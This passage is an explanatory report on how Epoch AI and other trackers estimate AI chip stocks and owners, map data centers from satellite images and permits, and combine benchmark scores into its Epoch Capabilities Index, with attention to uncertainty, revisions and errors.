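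The analysts run these calculations many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and publish the median and a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022 is 147,645 chips, with an interval from 113,423 to 191,482. The last digits aren't meaningful, but Epoch AI leaves them in because adding unrounded numbers is slightly more accurate.

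Some revisions have been larger than a typical uncertainty interval. Epoch AI first estimated from data centers that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed. In January 2026, new assumptions about which TPU generations Google was buying raised the estimated computing capacity of its TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

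H100-equivalents also measure theoretical speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compared that unit with Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. The new index still estimates what chips could do. In a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 system reached about half the predicted throughput.

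### From owners to users

To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to large cloud providers. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated individual buyers' shares of data center revenue. For 2024, these were about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

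Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data then compares these shares with what the buyers spent. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of its capital spending, which is hard to believe while AI was driving that spending up, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. It estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

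Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the uncertainty intervals for different owners are correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, Microsoft and Meta both have more than estimated, so their ranges could overlap even if Microsoft is almost certainly ahead. Errors in the other categories also affect the leftover category, "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data reports that until April 2026, chips that belonged to Oracle were counted a second time under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

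Chip ownership is a poor guide to which AI developer uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI started a separate series on users in September 2026. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) begins with OpenAI's disclosure that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and converts power to chips using the watts each type draws. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A second calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods use different evidence, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gives about a third more.

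The figure for Anthropic is less certain. It depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.11 million to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much of Anthropic's capacity consists of Amazon's chips.

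### The newest estimates and the missing models

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a sales update of 24 November 2026. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the previous quarter's compute. Across all the chipmakers it tracks, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

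*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter, estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold. Epoch AI also uses its sales total to estimate the coverage of its data center database. Its *Methodology* for data centers puts that coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

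The estimates for individual models are much less current. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025. The records have no larger estimate for any 2026 model, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 series. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, about ten times the size of Grok 4's. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model that is "probably Mythos 5". That would be a new record, but well below the trend.

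Chip counts can at least set a rough ceiling on training compute. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could produce about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days if all its chips worked on one model at 40% utilization. So enough hardware exists for a training run that continues the old trend, but a forecaster who extends that trend into 2027 still has to start from a mid-2025 data point.

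## Tracking data-center construction from satellite images and permits

Chip sales give a total for the world's AI computing capacity, but not where it is or when it starts running. Epoch AI's hub of AI data centers estimates capacity site by site. On 30 November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power capacity. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together (usually within 10 km), share an owner or operator, and run chips specialised for AI. Average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

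### Finding a site

No law requires companies to register data centers in a central database, so nobody has a complete list, according to *About our Data* by Data Center Map, a commercial directory dating back to 2007. Epoch AI's analysts start with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. For example, they first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times.

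Such leads often give only a city or county, so the analysts search the area in satellite images. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large, freshly cleared area with buildings on it. They confirmed that Amazon owned the site by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

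The hub's analysts give priority to the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They add a planned site only if construction has begun and they think the owner is likely to finish it. They accept smaller sites outside the United States to make the coverage less concentrated on the United States.

### Recognising the equipment

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, so analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually stand around the building or on its roof, and they appear in images as rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The substation that connects the site to the grid looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, though in China a building often covers it. According to the Federation of American Scientists'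 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

The type of cooling matters for the later calculations. A cooling tower releases heat through a few large fans, each several feet across. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans, 24 per unit at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. To count small fans, analysts have to buy images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

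### Permits and dates

A data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and local governments often put the files online. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, in which case the generators' combined capacity is a fair estimate of the site's peak power. This estimate has become less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they need to run the whole site. If the site generates its own electricity from natural gas, the application may also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

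Epoch AI uses permits to learn what is planned at a site and satellite images to see what has been built. Its analysts date the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, although clouds can hide the site. Workers still have to install racks and networks after the roof is complete, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days later. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the analysts wait until they see it before counting the building as operating.

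They also use less formal clues, such as parked cars. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked finished, and the date a regulatory filing had given for Building 4 had passed. But fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two buildings, so Epoch AI still counted only two buildings as operational. Such judgements affect the trend. If the record power for a single site doubles every ten months, a two-month error in a date has the same effect as a 15% error in power.

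### From cooling units to chips and dollars

To turn images into megawatts, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical curves to them. The curves estimate a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas follow:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

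total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence.

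The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For servers without detailed specifications, the combined figure is 1.74. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the analysts infer it from the chip ownership data, allowing for the usual one-quarter lag between sale and use.

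The first two buildings at Abilene, with an IT power of 206 megawatts (MW), show how this works. Nvidia rates the B200 chip in its GB200 servers at about 1,200 watts. Multiplied by 1.74, that is about 2,090 watts per chip, which gives roughly 98,700 chips. Epoch AI's record for the two buildings is 5.04 × 10^20 operations a second, or 100,800 chips at 5 × 10^15 each, only 2% more. Dividing by the H100's speed gives the capacity in H100-equivalents:

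5.04 × 10^20 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 254,674

When the analysts know the number of chips, they reverse the calculation and work out the IT power from it. They trust this estimate more than the one from cooling, but companies seldom disclose the number of chips.

Epoch AI also derives costs from its power estimates. It assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Abilene's estimated cost, at 824 MW, is therefore about $31 billion. When Epoch AI launched the hub in November 2025, it gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which is almost the same rate when divided by 1.14 to convert it to IT power. Epoch AI uses one rate for all chips and years because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. The hub's cost estimates are therefore proportional to its power estimates, and any error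 in power carries over to the cost.

### Omaha and Abilene

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

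144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures are less than 1% apart, but the permit confirms only the cooling capacity. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power could be from about 175 to 210 MW.

The Abilene data center is better documented than most sites. Crusoe, its developer, published its power capacity and chip count, and satellite images show the substations, chillers and gas turbines. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

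The choice affects the ranking. The whole site has four times the IT power of the first two buildings, which implies eight equal buildings. At 190 MW per building, Abilene would have about 1,090 MW of IT power, more than the 1,037 MW of Amazon's New Carlisle. The hub lists Abilene at 824 MW, in third place.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its model's estimates were almost exact for both. At other sites, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

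Larger errors are possible. The same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on its fan speed, which a photograph doesn't show. For Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. The worst mistake the analysts have described was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and the model estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but the same mistake at a smaller site might have produced a believable number.

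Most of the gaps in the ranking are smaller than a factor of 1.4. On 30 November, Colossus 2 ranked first with 1,246 MW, 20% more than New Carlisle. If 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the standard deviation is about 0.26 on a natural logarithmic scale, or 0.37 for the difference between two independent estimates. The gap between the two sites is 0.18 on this scale, so the chance that Colossus 2 is larger is about 70%. The chance is probably higher than that, because Epoch AI has more evidence for the biggest sites than for most.

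The hub's figures can also change quickly. On 27 November Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, a figure that rose by 300 MW over the next three days. According to a table that Epoch AI published in June, Prometheus was the world's largest data center by computing capacity on 28 May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. On 27 November it was not among the top five, the smallest of which had 637,000, but by 30 November it was back with 770,000. Meta can't have built that much in three days, so the analysts must have corrected their records. The June table also includes an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" that duplicates Omaha, so adding up the whole table counts Google's site twice.

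### How the first forecasts turned out

At the hub's launch, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. The last column of the table gives a rough check based on its later figures, calculated by multiplying IT power by the default PUE. For dates when only H100-equivalents are available, the site's IT power is scaled in proportion to them.

| Site | Forecast for reaching 1 GW | Total facility power implied by later figures |
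|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | About 1.05 GW in late March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | About 0.67 GW in early April; 1.3 GW expected in July |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.76 GW on 30 November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW on 30 November |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | About 0.58 GW in late May; 1.15 GW by 27 November |

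New Carlisle was about two months late and Colossus 2 probably about five. Fairwater Atlanta had not reached 1 GW more than eight months after the forecast date, and Prometheus had missed its date by six months. Part of the gap may come from lower power estimates rather than slower construction. Still, no site was clearly early, which suggests that data centers tend to finish later than permits and construction progress indicate, even when the forecast is only a few months ahead. A forecaster who uses the hub's dates for 2028 should expect delays.

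Plans also change. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. At launch, Epoch AI expected the whole site to be running by September 2027, but its later figures show the site still growing in the second quarter of 2028.

### What the hub misses

In November 2025 the hub covered 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered, a coverage of about 15%. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives 26% for the end of March, or 5.2 million out of 20.2 million. By 3 December coverage had reached 46%, with an interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is estimated from chip sales.

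Most of the increase in coverage came from adding sites. The hub's combined capacity would have grown even without any construction, so its growth is a poor measure of how fast the industry is expanding. The record for the largest site is more reliable, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and thinks it unlikely that it has missed many larger ones.

Coverage figures are also easy to misread. Epoch AI's hub covered about 15% of the world's AI compute and missed about 85%, but the technology news site TechSpot reported that the data centers too obscure for Epoch AI to find made up about 15%.

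Much of the missing capacity is probably in sites below 100 MW, which get little news coverage but can together hold a lot of computing. Epoch AI's cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. This gap may help explain why Epoch AI at first overcounted Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

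Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who uses it, and AI companies often keep their rental deals with cloud providers secret. Epoch AI names the owner of the chips for 90% of sites and at least one user for 74%, and marks some of these entries as speculative. When several companies share a site, outsiders usually can't tell how they divide it. The listed users of Colossus 2, for example, are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

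### SemiAnalysis and other trackers

The most detailed rival to Epoch AI's data-center tracker is SemiAnalysis' commercial *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 6,000 facilities belonging to over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. SemiAnalysis uses property records, permits, public records requests and satellite images, and analyses the images partly with computer vision. It also estimates how many megawatts OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building, split into training and inference. Customers receive a spreadsheet with quarterly updates. Epoch AI covers far fewer sites but publishes its sources and calculations for each one, so readers can check how it reached its figures.

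SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ on which sites are largest. According to *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis gave the top two places to Google's groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, and ranked New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW. SemiAnalysis counts campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast networks link them and a company can spread training across them, whereas Epoch AI lists Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs separately.

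Comparisons between sites also seem to depend on whether they are measured by computing or by power. By Epoch AI's figures, those three Google sites together had about 240,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, about half of New Carlisle's 470,000. But they use older chips that do less computing per watt. If all three had the same ratio of power to computing as Papillion, they would draw about 700 MW of IT power, more than New Carlisle's roughly 600 MW. SemiAnalysis also includes ordinary cloud computing in its totals. It estimates that Google's Columbus sites exceed 1 GW, but that only about 500 MW of that is for AI.

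The trackers also disagree about delays. In April 2026, Bloomberg used data from the research firm Sightline Climate to report that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the United States that year was under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that companies had cancelled half of the year's data centers. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. It argued that many of the supposedly delayed projects were announcements from inexperienced developers who had no permits, customers or equipment. It also reported that SemiAnalysis's forecast for the data centers hyperscalers would build themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had moved only about 1% in six months. But a stable forecast can still be wrong,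 and SemiAnalysis was defending a product that outsiders can't inspect.

Their examples are more convincing than the forecast. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 at the New Jersey data center it was building for the cloud company Nebius. A satellite image from 15 December showed workers still installing the second batch of chillers, so only about 25 MW was running. Images would not have been enough for a Stargate site in New Mexico. Oracle told investors the site would open in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis put the opening in 2029 after reading regulators' files on the gas pipeline it needs.

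The Federation of American Scientists also used images to check what companies announce. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers started building a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and planned to open it by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By August, the company had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

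By April 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The federation's report is not an independent test of Epoch AI's power estimates, because its author had worked on Epoch's hub, but anyone can check the turbine counts against the images.

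Ordinary images are much less useful once a building is finished, because little outside it changes. Thermal images could help show whether the chips inside are running, and Epoch AI already uses some taken by drones. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can pick out details about 3.5 metres across, fine enough to show heat from individual buildings.

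## Combining benchmarks into one capability score

Chips and buildings show how much computing power AI developers have, but trackers need benchmarks to measure what the models can do. Each benchmark is useful only for a while. If a test is far too hard, a weak model and a very weak one both score 0%. If it is too easy, a good model and an excellent one both score close to 100%, which researchers call saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

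Measuring a long trend therefore requires many benchmarks of different difficulty and a way to put their scores on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues, three of whom work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, published the approach behind the index.

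### How the index works

Epoch AI gives each model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two, its difficulty *D* and its slope *α*. The formula for a model's expected score is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

where e is about 2.718. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. It rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards 0% as capability decreases, and the slope determines how quickly.

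Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working machine learning code, has a slope of 0.08.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
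| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The last row follows from the formula, which can be rearranged to give capability from a score *s*:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ *α*

At 80% the logarithm is 1.39, and at 20% it is −1.39, so the two scores are 2.77 ÷ *α* capability points apart. That is 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, and at that rate they would go from 20% to 80% in two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models of similar capability near its own difficulty. Above that level it soon stops separating them well. A model at 165 would score 98.4% and one at 170 would score 99.4%, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

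The rearranged formula can also be used to compare models that have no test in common. A model that scores 50% on WeirdML has a capability of 145.4, and one that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 150, so the second is about 4.6 points ahead. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI's analysts estimate them together with the capabilities from the whole table of results. This works only if enough models have taken several of the same tests.

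The estimation is Bayesian: the analysts start with a wide range of possible values for each number and use the scores to narrow it. They publish the mean of what remains as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval. The calculation also allows for chance. Real scores scatter around the expected score *m*, with a standard deviation of

2*σ* × √(*m* × (1 − *m*))

where *σ* is the benchmark's own noise level. If *σ* is 0.1, a typical miss is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. Release dates, training compute and developers' names play no part in the calculation. A steady rise in the ECI over time is therefore a finding and not something the analysts assumed.

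The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchor scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, but 6 points for Claude Fable 5 and 18 points for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023.

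A model gets a combined score only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%, because results near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable it is. If a model qualifies, its other results count toward the score too. A very capable model might get above 90% on most of the available tests and so have no combined score until harder ones are available.

### The frontier score and the acceleration of 2024

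In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI, 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it, so their order was uncertain. Epoch AI fits its trend line to the models that set a record when they came out. The line rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026 (90% interval 165.2 to 175.0). Developers have released several stronger models since the September data. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

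Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Scores also jumped when reasoning models arrived. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for models without reasoning was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Epoch AI first reported an acceleration after extending the ECI back to December 2021, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It found that the frontier gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, using software that looks for the date when a trend line bends. The slope after the break was 1.95 times the slope before it, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. In earlier trials on artificial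 data with no acceleration, the software wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, so a positive result from this method alone is weak evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It covered four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each one predicted later models' results. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. The main criterion, chosen beforehand, was each curve's error over the following six months. As in real forecasting, the curves were fitted without the data they had to predict.

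On three of the four measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Some curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. The data therefore support an acceleration, but they aren't enough to tell whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

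WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's tight limits, with five attempts and no outside tools, are unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break in the trend reliably.

Another possible explanation is that the tests changed. Many benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these tests gained weight in the ECI, part of the acceleration would come from measuring a slightly different skill. WeirdML would not show that part, because it is a single test. The result for mathematics is some evidence against this explanation, because that index covers one subject throughout, but the index also combines older and newer tests. All three measures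 that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The evidence for faster progress is good in those fields but much weaker for tasks that are harder to check.

### One number for many skills

The ECI is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI found some support for this across 17 benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs (1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. However, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so correlations are higher for benchmarks whose few results span a long period, as Epoch AI acknowledges. High correlations are therefore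 less informative about models released in the same month, the comparison most customers care about.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for skills that the single score leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains the most of what is left, and so on. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half the variation. The second gave positive weight to tests in which models operate a computer or do office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-ranked models on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 ranked lowest.

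The second component was only borderline significant, and the analysts had filled gaps in the data with scores from similar models. But it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. More coding tests in the index would probably move Claude models up, and more image tests would probably favour Google's Gemini models. A small gap between two developers' models on the ECI therefore depends partly on which tests Epoch AI includes.

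Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

In 2026, outside researchers rebuilt the index with four separate skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. Separate scores can show differences that a single score hides. For example, most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles easily but do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. However, only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, which is barely enough data to estimate four skills. Without additional assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of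 skills. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human comparison groups differently.

The choice of curve also affects the scores. Every benchmark in the ECI has the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched, so a rise from 50% to 80% always counts as much as one from 80% to 94%. The data do not require that equivalence. A different curve would leave the order of the models roughly the same but change the distances between them, which forecasters depend on when they extend the trend line. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that is true only if the curve is right. The choice of curve is unlikely to have created the acceleration, though, because a smooth change of curve would stretch the scale gradually and would not put a bend in the middle of 2024.

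### Missing tests and revised scores

The 2025 version of the calculation by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The gaps aren't random. Epoch AI said when it launched the ECI that it tests frontier models first, so it has fewer scores for smaller ones. Developers also choose which results to publish and have a reason to leave out bad ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. It can do less about models that developers have optimised for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among models with public weights, in which case the index would understate how far they trail the best closed models.

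Missing tests can make a score very uncertain. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end is above GPT-5's score.

Refitting the index also shifts past scores, even for models that nobody has retested, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Comparing the scores from the 2025 paper with those of September 2026 shows how large these shifts are. Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. One unit on that scale corresponds to 20 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 23.8 ECI points.

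| Model | 2025 paper, converted to the ECI scale | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

The largest change equals about two months of progress at the current rate, so it hardly affects a trend over three years. But it reversed the order of o1 and Claude Opus 4. Part of the change may have other causes, since the paper scored particular reasoning settings and the ECI gives one score per model. Revisions can also affect the trend indirectly, because Epoch AI draws its line only through record-setting models and a change of half a point can add a model to the line or remove one.

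### Errors in the benchmarks

Benchmarks contain mistakes, such as wrong answers in the key or tests that reject correct solutions, and these limit how high a model can score. Suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, but a tenth of its tasks are faulty. A model that solved every sound task would score 90%. The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, so based on this benchmark alone it would put the model at 145.4 + 2.2 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 156. More capable models would also get 156, so the capability score would stop rising even as models improved.

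The full calculation reduces the problem. Other benchmarks also affect the model's score, and a benchmark whose results often miss the prediction gets a higher noise level, which lowers its influence. The estimate could also adjust to the ceiling by giving the faulty benchmark a gentler slope, but that would distort the scores of weaker models. If many benchmarks have errors, the strongest models will tend to look closer together than they are.

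Ho and colleagues cite Epoch AI's reviews of two benchmarks as evidence of high error rates. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs, and OSWorld tests whether they can operate a computer. Ho and colleagues also found that predicting METR's time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores was less accurate than guessing the average every time. Errors in the benchmark or developers' specialisation in coding could explain this, because both make a model's score differ from the one the formula predicts. Telling them apart requires checking the tasks by hand.

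When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores are all at the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the benchmark is. The first model to do well may therefore get too much credit until more models do well and the estimate improves.

Correcting a benchmark changes its set of tasks, so analysts must either retest old models, which are often no longer available, or enter the corrected version as a separate benchmark. If they keep both versions, nearly the same questions count twice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting any benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions. This is because the calculation treats each benchmark's average as a single result, as results for individual questions are often unavailable.

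Saturated benchmarks can stay in the index. They no longer separate the newest models, but they still help to place the older ones that make up the early part of the trend. Removing a faulty benchmark is harder, because every score must be re-estimated and some models may be left with fewer than four usable results.

### The Artificial Analysis average

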